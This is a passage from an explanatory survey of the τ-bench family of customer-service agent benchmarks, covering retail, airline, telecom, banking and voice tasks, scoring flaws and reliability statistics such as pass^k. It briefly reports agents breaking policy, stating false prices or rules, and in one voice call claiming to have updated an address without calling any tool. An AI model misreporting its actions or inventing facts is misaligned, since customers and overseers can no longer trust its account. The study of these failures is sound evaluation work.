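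GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents tested, so its judgments call for caution. Cao and colleagues therefore read all 131 airline passes it had flagged and agreed that about 94% to 95% contained a real violation. This check supports the flagged cases but does not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. The method also treats every violation as equally serious. In the flagged airline passes, only about a quarter to a third of the violations were actions that broke the policy. Many of the others were false statements about the rules or about data such as prices.

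An example from *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) shows how much the seriousness of a violation matters. Sharma and her colleagues built software that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks transcripts against them, and they applied it to 424 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one run, a customer named Sophia had seven reservations and suspected that some were mistakes. The agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found the clashes, cancelled the two bookings she chose and earned a perfect reward. Its violations included writing to her in the same message as a tool call and remarking that her itinerary now made more sense, although the policy bars subjective comments. The software also marked the agent down for not looking up the reservations again afterwards, a step that came from the software's own predicted plan and that the airline's policy did not require.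 Few managers would count this as a failed call, but most would object to an agent that made up a price, and a simple count of passes with violations does not distinguish between the two.

Weaker models may break rules in most of their conversations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that, on a still later version of the benchmark, GLM-4.7-Flash violated policy at least once in 123 of 164 runs and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 151 of 163. Those counts include runs that failed under the benchmark's reward, so they do not show how many passing runs included a violation.

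The original style of reward is still in use. *AppSci-Bench* (November 2026) includes an airline task adapted from τ²-bench. A language model judges whether the agent complied with the policy, and the benchmark records the verdict but doesn't count it toward the score. Keeping the old formula makes the new scores comparable with published ones, but they can still miss policy violations.

### How the agents of 2024 performed

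Yao and colleagues tested 12 language models, running each task at least three times. The table shows the average share of successful attempts for seven of the models.

| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| Mistral Large | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% |
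| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.7% | 31.6% |

These scores are now out of date, as GPT-5's results on the same tasks show. At the time, the best available agent failed almost two in five retail customers and almost two in three airline customers. It was also inconsistent, with less than a 25% chance of completing the same retail task in eight attempts out of eight.

Mixtral was among the worst models on the retail tasks but came close to GPT-4o on the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules. One possible reason is that an agent can pass by doing nothing when the policy forbids a request, because the correct final database is then the unchanged one.

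The strongest models did better when they used their built-in format for tool calls than when they wrote each action as ordinary text. Models that wrote actions as text did better when they wrote some reasoning before each one, but adding a separate "think" tool to models with built-in tool calls did not help.

Yao and colleagues, announcing the results on Sierra's website, concluded that simple agents of this kind were not reliable enough and that businesses needed more sophisticated designs, which Sierra sells. The announcement describes the supervisory models that monitor the company's own agents but gives no τ-bench score for them. The scores support the conclusion that simple agents were not reliable enough, but the experiment did not test whether Sierra's approach would have done better.

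To find out what was going wrong, the researchers took one GPT-4o attempt at each of the 115 retail tasks and read the 40 that failed. In four, the fault lay in the customer's instructions, which contained a typing error or an ambiguity that the researchers then fixed. The other 36 were the agent's own failures:

- In 20, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter. The agent searched the stock but did not pick the one lamp that fitted.
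- In nine, it made the wrong decision under the shop's rules. A customer wanted to exchange a couple of items. The policy warns that the agent can use the exchange tool only once per order and must collect all the items first. GPT-4o exchanged one item immediately, so it could not exchange the other.
- In seven, it completed only part of the request. A customer asked it to correct the address on all her orders, and it stopped after checking one.

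In the exchange case, the simulated user agreed to the first exchange without knowing that it would rule out another. Yao and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since customers rightly do not study a shop's internal procedures, and that the agent has to protect them from such mistakes. Confirmation alone is a weak safeguard because a customer can say yes to each step and still not get what they asked for.

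By this count, only a quarter of GPT-4o's retail failures came from misunderstanding the rules. Most were errors in searching records, doing arithmetic or keeping track of a long request. A retailer could reduce some of these with better search tools or a checklist, without making the agent better at following policy.

### Taking the policy away

If a benchmark measures rule-following, agents should do much worse on it when they cannot read the rules. Yao and colleagues tested this by deleting the policy from the agent's system prompt and measuring the success rate again.

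| Model | Retail, with policy | Retail, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

Without the shop's policy, GPT-4o kept 93% of its retail score. Without the airline's, it kept about a third. (Its starting score of 33.2% for the airline is slightly below the 35.2% in the main results.)

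The retail rules are simple and mostly common sense, such as allowing a customer to exchange an order only after it has been delivered. But the airline's baggage allowance depends on the combination of membership level and cabin, and an agent cannot work it out without reading the table. Yao and colleagues infer that most retail successes came from using the tools intuitively, and that the agents may not have made full use of the policy. The researchers chose both businesses partly because they could write plausible policies from common sense, which helps explain why common sense was often enough for the retail tasks.

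Two features of the benchmark probably made the retail drop smaller still. The tools continued to enforce some rules by returning errors, so an agent without the policy could discover those rules by breaking them. The reward also does not check for confirmation, so an agent that no longer knew it had to ask before making a return could stop asking without lowering its score. The experiment therefore shows that careful reading of the policy scored hardly any better than sensible guessing, but it does not prove that GPT-4o ignored the shop's policy when it had one.

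Chance may also explain part of the retail result. A fall of 4.4 percentage points is about five tasks out of 115. The same agent, with its policy, scored 65.2% in the single run the researchers used for their failure analysis, four points above its average. The airline drop of 22.4 points, or about 11 tasks out of 50, is much harder to attribute to chance.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's airline score barely changed without the policy, for a different reason. It passed so few of these tasks with the policy that its score could not fall much, and Yao and colleagues conclude that it could not handle the airline's complex rules. A small drop can thus mean that the task did not need the rules or that the agent could not apply them. The score with the policy helps distinguish the two. GPT-4o scored high in retail, so the rules were mostly unnecessary there, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored very low on the airline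 tasks.

For a business with unusual rules, a pass on a retail task is weak evidence that an agent will follow them. It may show only that the agent can use a database correctly and has a reasonable idea of how shops work. The airline tasks come closer to testing whether an agent can apply a rule it would not have guessed, and GPT-4o failed about two-thirds of them despite being given the rules.

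### What the simplified businesses leave out

Both businesses are much tidier than real ones. Yao and colleagues tried to make the databases, tools and policies as simple as possible while keeping them realistic. The airline flies between 20 US cities, with direct or one-stop routes. The shop lets a customer change or cancel a pending order only once, and exchange an item only for another version of the same product. The researchers say these limits made the tasks and tools easier to design and gave the agent rules to follow. GPT-4 wrote the code that generated the customers and orders, and people fixed its minor bugs, so the records have little of the mess that builds up in a real company's files.

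τ-bench requires each task to have one correct final database, so it cannot include a complaint that two good employees might settle differently. The task writer must first add a detail that makes one of the settlements wrong. Many service desks let staff use discretion in such cases, for example by waiving a fee for a loyal customer or choosing between a refund and a voucher after a long delay. τ-bench also excludes policies that contradict themselves and customers who have no firm preference and want advice.

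Yao and colleagues defend this simplicity by arguing that the parts of a simulated business must be logically consistent, and that people must be able to work out the right answer to each task by hand. Writing the tasks takes effort, but grading is then fast and objective and needs no human judge. The researchers preferred a small set of carefully checked tasks, run many times, to a large set of doubtful ones. The best agents of 2024 often failed even in these simplified businesses.

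That last point has weakened as agents have improved, but the rest of the defence is sound for comparing agents. Every agent faces the same records and the same standard, and nobody has to argue about whether an answer was good enough. The defence is less persuasive when the claim is that an agent follows rules well, because the cases that are easiest to grade are also those in which the rules leave no room for judgement.

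Yao and colleagues suggest making the policies more complex, moving into fields such as medicine, tax and law, and using language models to check that the agent followed particular rules. Such checks would catch the missing confirmation in Mei Davis's case, but they would also bring back some of the unreliable judgement that the single correct database was meant to remove. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 of GPT-5's assessments by hand and could not confirm 16 of them.

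## Sharing control with the user, and the later τ-bench versions

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk, and the agent makes every change to the records. But in technical support, the customer has the faulty device. *τ²-Bench*, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), adds a simulated mobile phone company to the two older businesses and gives the phone company's customers their own tools. They call this dual control because both the agent and the user can act on the shared situation.

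### A phone that will not connect

Suppose a customer on holiday abroad reports that her mobile data has stopped working. The agent looks up her account, sees that roaming, which lets a phone use foreign networks, is off for her line, and uses a tool to turn it on. Her phone still has no connection, because she put it in airplane mode for the flight and forgot about it. The agent has no tool to read or change this setting. It has to ask her to look at the icons at the top of her screen, work out from her answer what is wrong, and then ask her to turn airplane mode off and test the connection.

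In the benchmark, a language model plays the customer and has 30 tools for operating a mock phone, 15 that read its state and 15 that change it. When the agent asks about airplane mode, for example, the simulated user calls a tool and reports the result. Barres and colleagues kept these tools simple and had the user act only when the agent asked, so that the user would still need help. The user can also check the mock phone for facts that a simulated user in τ-bench might have to make up, and the researchers found fewer user errors in telecom conversations than in retail or airline ones.

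### Two players, each with part of the picture

Yao and colleagues modelled a τ-bench task as a decision problem for the agent alone. When the customer can also act, the matching model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Its state consists of the company's records, which the agent can see and change, and the phone's settings, which the customer can see and change. Each learns about the other's part only through messages. The two parts still affect each other, since the phone cannot connect abroad until the agent turns on roaming in the records.

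Formally, the process is the tuple

(S, {A_i}, {O_i}, T, R, U, M), where i is either the agent or the user.

- S is the set of possible states. Each state combines the agent's database, the user's database and the history of everything the players have said and done.
- A_i contains the actions open to player i, which are calls to that player's own tools and messages to the other player. Only one player acts per turn.
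- O_i contains what player i can observe, namely the results of its own tool calls and the other player's messages.
- T: S × A → S × O is the transition function. It gives the new state and the new observation that follow an action.
- R: S → [0, 1] is the reward, which depends on the state reached.
- U contains the instructions, both the customer's scenario and the company's policy.
- M is the set of possible messages.

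The process is decentralised because neither player sees the whole state or chooses both players' actions. In the roaming case, the agent can learn about the phone only if the customer looks at it and describes it correctly.

### Building tasks out of small faults

Each τ-bench task had been rewritten by hand several times. For telecom, Barres and colleagues wrote a set of small faults and had a program combine them into tasks. Each fault comes with three kinds of function.

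| Kind of function | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Creates the fault | Turn airplane mode on |
| Solution | Repairs it, using a tool the agent or user has | Toggle airplane mode |
| Assertion | Checks the final state | Service status is "connected" |

The researchers sorted the faults into 15 groups, with mutually exclusive or alternative faults in the same group. The program builds a task by taking at most one fault from each group. Even three groups of two faults each would give 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 tasks, because each group contributes one of its two faults or none, and a task with no faults doesn't count. The full set has 2,285 tasks covering three complaints: no service, no mobile data, and picture messages that will not send.

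The program then checks that every task can be solved and that every step of the solution is necessary. It creates the faults, applies the solutions and confirms that the assertions all hold after the last solution has run, but not before. For the customer abroad, turning on roaming or turning off airplane mode alone must not solve the task.

Barres and colleagues used 114 of the 2,285 tasks in their experiments, chosen to balance the three complaints and the number of faults, which ranges from two to nine. All the tasks take place in a company with five price plans, nine phone lines and four customers. The 2,285 tasks are different combinations of a modest set of faults, so their number is weak evidence of how many of the problems on a real support line the benchmark covers.

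Telecom grading uses only the assertions, so an agent can pass by any route that leaves the phone working, whereas a τ-bench agent has to reproduce one exact database. However, a telecom agent could also pass after making an unnecessary change to the customer's account, unless one of the assertions covered that change.

### What guiding a user cost the agents

The telecom tasks were hard for the models of early 2025. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 completed 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 42% of the telecom tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49%. Barres and colleagues ran gpt-4.1 and o4-mini in three modes to find out how much of the difficulty came from working through another person.

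| Mode | Who operates the phone | What the agent has at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No user | The agent | A ticket describing the problem and the criteria for success |
| Normal | The simulated user | The policy, and whatever the user reports |
| Solution supplied | The simulated user | The full sequence of tool calls for both players |

When the models had to guide a user instead of having sole control, gpt-4.1's score fell by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. Adding these drops to their scores with a user implies that the two models completed about 52% and 67% of the tasks when they worked alone.

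The faults and the model are the same in both modes, so the drop fairly measures how much worse an agent does when it has to work through this simulated user. The drop reflects more than skill at communicating, though. When the user comes in, the agent loses the phone's controls, the ticket and the criteria for success, so it has to draw the problem out of the customer and judge for itself when the repair is complete. The simulated user can also make mistakes. Giving the agent the same ticket in both modes would separate some of these causes.

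The results reported by Barres and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that coordination and communication are critical bottlenecks "over pure reasoning capabilities". Working alone, gpt-4.1 failed about 48% of the tasks, and adding a user raised its failure rate to 66%. For o4-mini, the rate rose from about 33% to 58%. In both cases, the failure rate without a user was more than half the rate with one. Supplying the solution also improved both models' scores, especially o4-mini's, which suggests that working out the repair was a substantial part of the problem.

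Success fell as tasks required more actions, and in the normal mode it was close to zero beyond seven actions. The advantage of working alone also shrank, from 30 or 40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones. Some decline is expected, since an agent that gets each action right 90% of the time will get eight in a row right only 43% of the time. But the type of problem also changed with length. Complaints about service needed 2.3 actions on average, mobile data 4.3 and picture messages 6.0, and only picture-message tasks needed more than eight. An agent often has to restore service and data before it can repair picture messages, so we can't tell from the experiment whether agents failed because these tasks were longer or because they were more complicated.

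Agents also tended to do better when the simulated user was a 41-year-old office administrator comfortable with using a phone than when it was a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. When the simulated user had no description, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

### A bank whose rules the agent has to find

τ³-bench came out on 18 March 2026, according to Barres's own website. Sierra's announcement, *τ³-Bench*, lists three changes: corrections to the retail, airline and telecom tasks, a banking domain, and voice conversations.

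Agents in the earlier versions start with the complete policy and a list of every tool. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking domain in which they have to search for both. The bank has 698 documents on products, procedures and internal rules, totaling about 195,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The agent starts with 14 tools. There are 51 more, and it can use each one only after finding that tool's name in the documents. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents, and the longest needs 33 calls.

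The difficulty often lies in how the rules interact. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. In another, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a credit increase while a dispute is pending, so an agent that files the dispute first will fail the task even if it handles each request correctly.

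The table shows how often three of the tested models succeeded on a single attempt, depending on how they got their documents.

| Model | Necessary documents supplied | Search with command-line tools | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 24.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 20.6% | 18.6% |

The best result with any search method was 25.5%. No model reached 40% even when given exactly the right documents, so finding the rules was only part of the problem. Irrelevant material lowered scores. When Shi and colleagues put all 698 documents in the prompt, the best models completed about 12% of the tasks.

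Removing the documents cut the average to about 2%, and those successes came from two tasks that check whether an agent invents an answer when it has no information. In τ-bench's retail domain, by contrast, GPT-4o kept most of its score without the shop's policy. A pass in the banking domain is therefore much better evidence that an agent used the written rules than a pass in retail, because agents can complete almost no banking tasks with common sense alone.

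The documents are tidier than Sierra's description of "messy, evolving knowledge bases" suggests. Language models wrote most of them from a structured list of products and terms. Shi and colleagues chose this method partly because it keeps the documents consistent with one another. An agent here has to combine many rules but rarely has to decide which of two contradictory documents is out of date.

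### Speaking instead of typing

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the voice version of the benchmark, turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into simulated phone calls. The agents run on models that take in and produce speech directly, and both sides can talk at once. The simulator advances each call in 200-millisecond steps and does not have to run in real time, so a slow but capable language model can play the caller.

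In clean calls, the caller has an American accent and there is no background noise. Realistic calls add other accents, street noise, gaps in the audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks meant for someone else in the room.

| Voice agent | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% |
| Google | 31% | 26% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks by text, but it reasons before it answers, while the voice agents are built to reply at once. GPT-4.1, a text model without that reasoning step, completed 54%, only three points more than the best voice agent on clean calls, so much of the gap between GPT-5 and the voice agents may come from the missing reasoning. Ray and colleagues suggest testing text models with separate speech recognition and speech synthesis to help distinguish the effect of speech from that of reasoning.

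Many calls failed at the identity check. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out, and without the right account they could do nothing else. In one call, an agent said it had updated a shipping address when it had not called any tool. OpenAI's agent always responded when it should have, but it ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and asides that needed no response.

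In retail calls, adding accents to otherwise clean audio lowered xAI's score by 18 points and Google's by one. The accents came from synthetic voices, and Ray and colleagues call the finding indicative. A company whose customers have many accents still has reason to run this test on its own callers.

### When more than two parties are involved

Coordination is different when a third party is involved, because the agent has to combine what several people know or want. TheAgentCompany has small examples, such as a meeting that suits Liu Qiang only on Thursday, but Xu and colleagues reported results by department and by website, so the results for these tasks are mixed with those for others.

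*τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests an agent as a developer that builds a customer-service agent for a business. The finished agent then serves simulated customers, and a full run of 53 tasks scores 3,365 of these conversations. In some tasks, part of the requirements is known only to a simulated client, whom the developer has to interview. In ten tasks, the client's software also contains faults that the developer has to discover. This setup adds difficulty because a question the developer forgets to ask the client can later cause a failure for the customer.

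*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) adds services instead of people. It tests agents in 25 settings, 14 of which combine services such as flights, hotels and restaurants. The agent has to carry details from one booking to the next, but it still deals with a single customer. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, succeeded in all three attempts on 41.1% of tasks. A language model rated the helpfulness of its conversations at 4.95 out of 5 on average. Either helpful-sounding conversations often left the work undone, or the pass rule, which requires every expected tool call and output, also failed some good ones. Neither T1-BENCH nor the service desks in τ²-bench and τ³-bench test what an agent does when two holders of a joint account give it conflicting instructions.

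### Where the scores stand

By late 2026, the parts of the τ-bench family had moved very far apart.

| Part | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 34% (gpt-4.1, 2025) | 99.1% (JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, November 2026) |
| Airline | 56% (gpt-4.1, 2025) | 83% (GPT-5, March 2026) |
| Retail | 74% (gpt-4.1, 2025) | 81% (GPT-5, March 2026) |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) |
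| Voice, realistic calls | 38% (xAI, March 2026) | |

The latest telecom figure, 99.1%, comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a ranking by a company that tests models independently of their developers. That is one failure in 114 tasks, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. A high telecom score is weak evidence that an agent follows rules carefully elsewhere. GLM-4.7-Flash, for example, ranks third at 98.8% but broke policy in most of its runs in the study of agent insurance. Some of the rise in scores may also come from training for the benchmark, since Barres and colleagues were already citing a project that generated training conversations for τ-bench in 2025.

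In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced telecom with banking in its overall index because harder tasks separate the leading models better. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. First and third place differ by less than one task out of 97, so the order means very little. Artificial Analysis has since replaced banking in the index with AutomationBench, so its banking list may lack some of the newest models.

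One model can score very differently across τ-bench domains, so a "τ-bench score" is ambiguous unless the domain is given. According to the *tau-bench* page on LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores, the developer Aleph Alpha reports that its Kolibri-1 completes 94.7% of telecom tasks, 76.7% of airline tasks, 69.9% of retail tasks and 38.1% of banking tasks.

### Why the numbers do not line up

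GPT-5 completed 60% of the airline tasks when Cao and colleagues ran the original τ-bench, but 83% in the text results that Ray and colleagues reported for τ²-bench. Faulty tasks can account for a gap this large, so the higher score does not show that GPT-5 improved. According to the *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems. On the same site, several agents score about 80% on the remaining 26 tasks, and several score in the fifties on the original 50.

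The model that simulates the customer has also changed, from GPT-4 in τ-bench to gpt-4.1 in τ²-bench and GPT-5.2 in the banking domain. A customer who volunteers an order number early makes the agent's job easier, so replacing the customer's model can change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same.

Prompts and tools affect scores just as much. When Barres and colleagues rewrote the telecom policy as a step-by-step procedure, scores rose slightly in the normal mode but fell when the agent already had the solution. In the banking domain, Claude Opus 4.5 scored seven points higher with command-line search than with keyword search. It beat Gemini 3 Flash when both used command-line search but lost to it when both used keyword search, so a ranking of models can depend on a search tool that a company might not use.

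Even comparisons between voice and text need care. Sierra's *τ-voice* post calls the tasks, tools, policies and evaluator "byte-for-byte identical" to those for text agents. But Ray and colleagues used a language model to check what the agent told the caller, because an exact text search is unreliable when a number can be said aloud in many ways. They also gave voice agents extra instructions about spelling out names.

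The rise in banking scores combines several of these changes. The first leading score, 25.5%, came from the best of several search methods. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* update, but in a new setup that let each model choose freely among all the methods. In August, Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.0.1 of the tasks, which also corrected grading errors in conversations where the agent recovers from a setback. The agents have very probably improved, but the published figures do not show how much of the rise from 25.5% to 51.3% comes from that improvement.

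A reader can compare two scores only if both reports describe the set-up. *Learning on the Job*, a July 2026 paper unrelated to the MUSE paper of the same title, names the task version and the model that plays the customer for banking. Many developers leave these details out. Sierra created the *τ-Bench leaderboard* in response, and it marks an entry as verified when the developer has supplied complete transcripts and a check has confirmed the result. Verification shows that the agent earned the score under the benchmark's rules, but it would not detect a faulty task or a lenient grader.

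The size of a reported improvement can also depend on the starting point. Sierra reports that pass^4, the chance that an agent completes the same task on all four attempts, "more than doubled" in banking between March and May, from 9.3% to 20.6%. But Shi and colleagues had already recorded 13.4% in March, using GPT-5.2 and a different search method. From that score, the best pass^4 rose by about half.

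## Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent that handles one refund correctly will do it again for the next customer. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") with τ-bench to measure this. Pass^k is the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks.

Yao and colleagues contrast pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, with pass@k, an older measure from programming that gives the chance that at least one does. Pass@k suits programming because a programmer can run ten candidate programs through a set of tests and keep one that works, but an airline can't issue ten refunds and then choose the correct one. When k is 1, both measures equal the average success rate, pass^1.

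### Estimating pass^k from a set of runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The denominator counts every possible group of k attempts, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only successes. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of these estimates over all its tasks.

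With 6 successes in 8 attempts and k = 4, there are 70 possible groups of four attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes. The pass^4 estimate is therefore 15/70, or 21%. For pass@4, the evaluator subtracts the share of groups that contain only failures from 1. With just two failures, no group of four can contain only failures, so pass@4 is 100%. Both figures come from the same eight attempts, so a developer who publishes only pass@4 gives a very flattering picture of the agent's reliability.

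Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.75⁴, or 32%, but this method's estimates are too high on average, because lucky results raise them by more than unlucky results lower them. Counting groups avoids this bias but requires at least k attempts at each task.

### Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time

Imagine one agent that has a 60% chance of solving each task, and another that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest.

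| | Erratic agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass^8 | 1.7% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 99.9% | 60% |

The 1.7% is 0.6 to the eighth power. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) states the general rule that pass^k equals p^k when each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p. This rule holds for a single task, but applying it to the average success rate over many tasks gives only a lower limit on pass^k, because real agents succeed much more often on some tasks than on others.

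In 2024, GPT-4o scored above 60% on τ-bench's retail tasks when given one attempt at each, but under 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts (pass^8). These results fell between the two extremes. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have almost always succeeded on a fair number of tasks.

Newer models differ widely in how consistently they succeed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as insurance claims and hotel bookings.

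| Model | pass^1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score within a point of each other on single attempts, but about four-fifths of GPT-6 Astra's successes came on tasks it never failed, compared with less than a third of Kimi-K3's.

The two models would still fail about the same number of customers if the customers brought the same mix of requests. A business could keep GPT-6 Astra away from the requests it tends to fail, if it can recognise them in advance. Retrying would help more often with Kimi-K3, or with Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. But retrying works only if someone can detect the failure and undo what the agent did.

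The gap also appears in programming work, where models' pass@3 scores on the benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) are two to three times their pass^3 scores.

### What changes between attempts and what does not

Every attempt at a τ-bench task uses the same database, policy and hidden customer instructions, and only the wording of the messages varies at random. A high pass^k therefore shows that an agent handles small differences in how one conversation unfolds, but not how it would handle a renamed tool, a revised refund rule or a customer whose circumstances differ slightly.

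Developers can reduce the randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, so that it picks the most likely next word each time. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever a model allowed it and still saw results change between runs. They point to causes such as tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the provider's servers are.

The amount of variation may itself change from one round of testing to the next. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet model's results varied between runs on 25.3% of 87 tasks. When the researchers ran 50 of those tasks in a separate round with the same configuration, results varied on 23 of them (46.0%). Repeated runs from a single round may therefore give a poor estimate of how consistent an agent will be later.

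### How precisely 50 tasks can measure an agent

Suppose an agent attempts each of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks once and succeeds on half. The usual 95% confidence interval is

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50)

or 50% plus or minus about 14 percentage points. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise with many fresh sets of 50 tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the agent's true success rate on tasks of that kind. An agent that scores 50% might therefore have a true rate of 40% or 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

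Running the same 50 tasks again is cheaper than writing new ones, but it removes only part of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two parts. For M tasks with N attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(τ² + w/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and w measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. The variance between attempts at a task with success probability p is p(1 − p), and w is the average of this over tasks. More attempts per task shrink w/N but don't affect the τ² term, so only adding tasks reduces both.

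For example, suppose an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each of half the tasks and a 20% chance on each of the others. Then τ² is 0.09 and w is 0.16.

| Test design | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one attempt each | 50 | ±14 points |
| 50 tasks, 10 attempts each | 500 | ±9 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited attempts | | ±8 points |
| 500 tasks, one attempt each | 500 | ±4 points |

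For the same 500 runs, using new tasks gives a margin half as wide as repeating the old ones. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 20 attempts per task gave Claude Opus 5's overall score a margin of about ±3.7 points, only slightly narrower than the ±4.1 or so it would have been with one attempt per task. Claude Opus 5 finished just over a point ahead of GPT-5.4, and even after more than 10,000 runs of each model, Li and colleagues treat the two models' overall scores as compatible with a tie.

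Repeating the listed tasks is enough for a claim about those tasks alone, but for a claim about similar tasks, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative selection. Even the wider margin assumes that the listed tasks are independent draws from the larger population, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that benchmark designers may have chosen them deliberately or written groups of related ones. For instance, the telecom tasks in τ²-bench recombine a modest set of faults.

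### What a perfect record leaves open

An agent that passes 50 trials out of 50 may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate were 6%, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 50 independent trials without a failure. In general, the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with n clean trials is the f that solves

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

When an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. That bound is 6% after 50 trials, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after about 3,000. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The best telecom scores of 99.1%, which amount to one failure in 114 tasks, are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 4% on similar tasks.

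The rule requires independent trials, and repeated attempts at the same few tasks don't qualify if the claim is about the whole job. Suppose an agent runs 50 tasks 60 times each and never fails. Those 3,000 runs are good evidence that it fails fewer than one in a thousand attempts at those 50 tasks. But they cover only 50 of the job's tasks, so the agent could still fail every time on up to 6% of the others.

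The acceptable failure rate depends on the deployment. In *New Paper*, a post about their study of agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences. Demonstrating such a rate would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials even if the agent never failed, far more than the number of tasks in any benchmark described so far.

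### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents, because the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure, what demands an agent will face or which conditions a guarantee would cover. They therefore looked for qualities that recur in the standards for aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, chose four, and measured them in twelve ways.

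| Quality | Measure | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across repeated runs |
| | Types of action | The mix of actions in each run |
| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with and without tool failures |
| | Altered tools | Success with original and changed data formats and names |
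| | Reworded requests | Success with original and paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations were |

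The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the leading models of late 2026 are missing. Each model was tested on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that involves web browsing and reading files. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions.

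For each task, the outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. In five runs, five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the researchers wanted to separate consistency from accuracy. With enough runs, the selective agent from the earlier example would score 1 and the erratic one 0.04, although both succeed 60% of the time.

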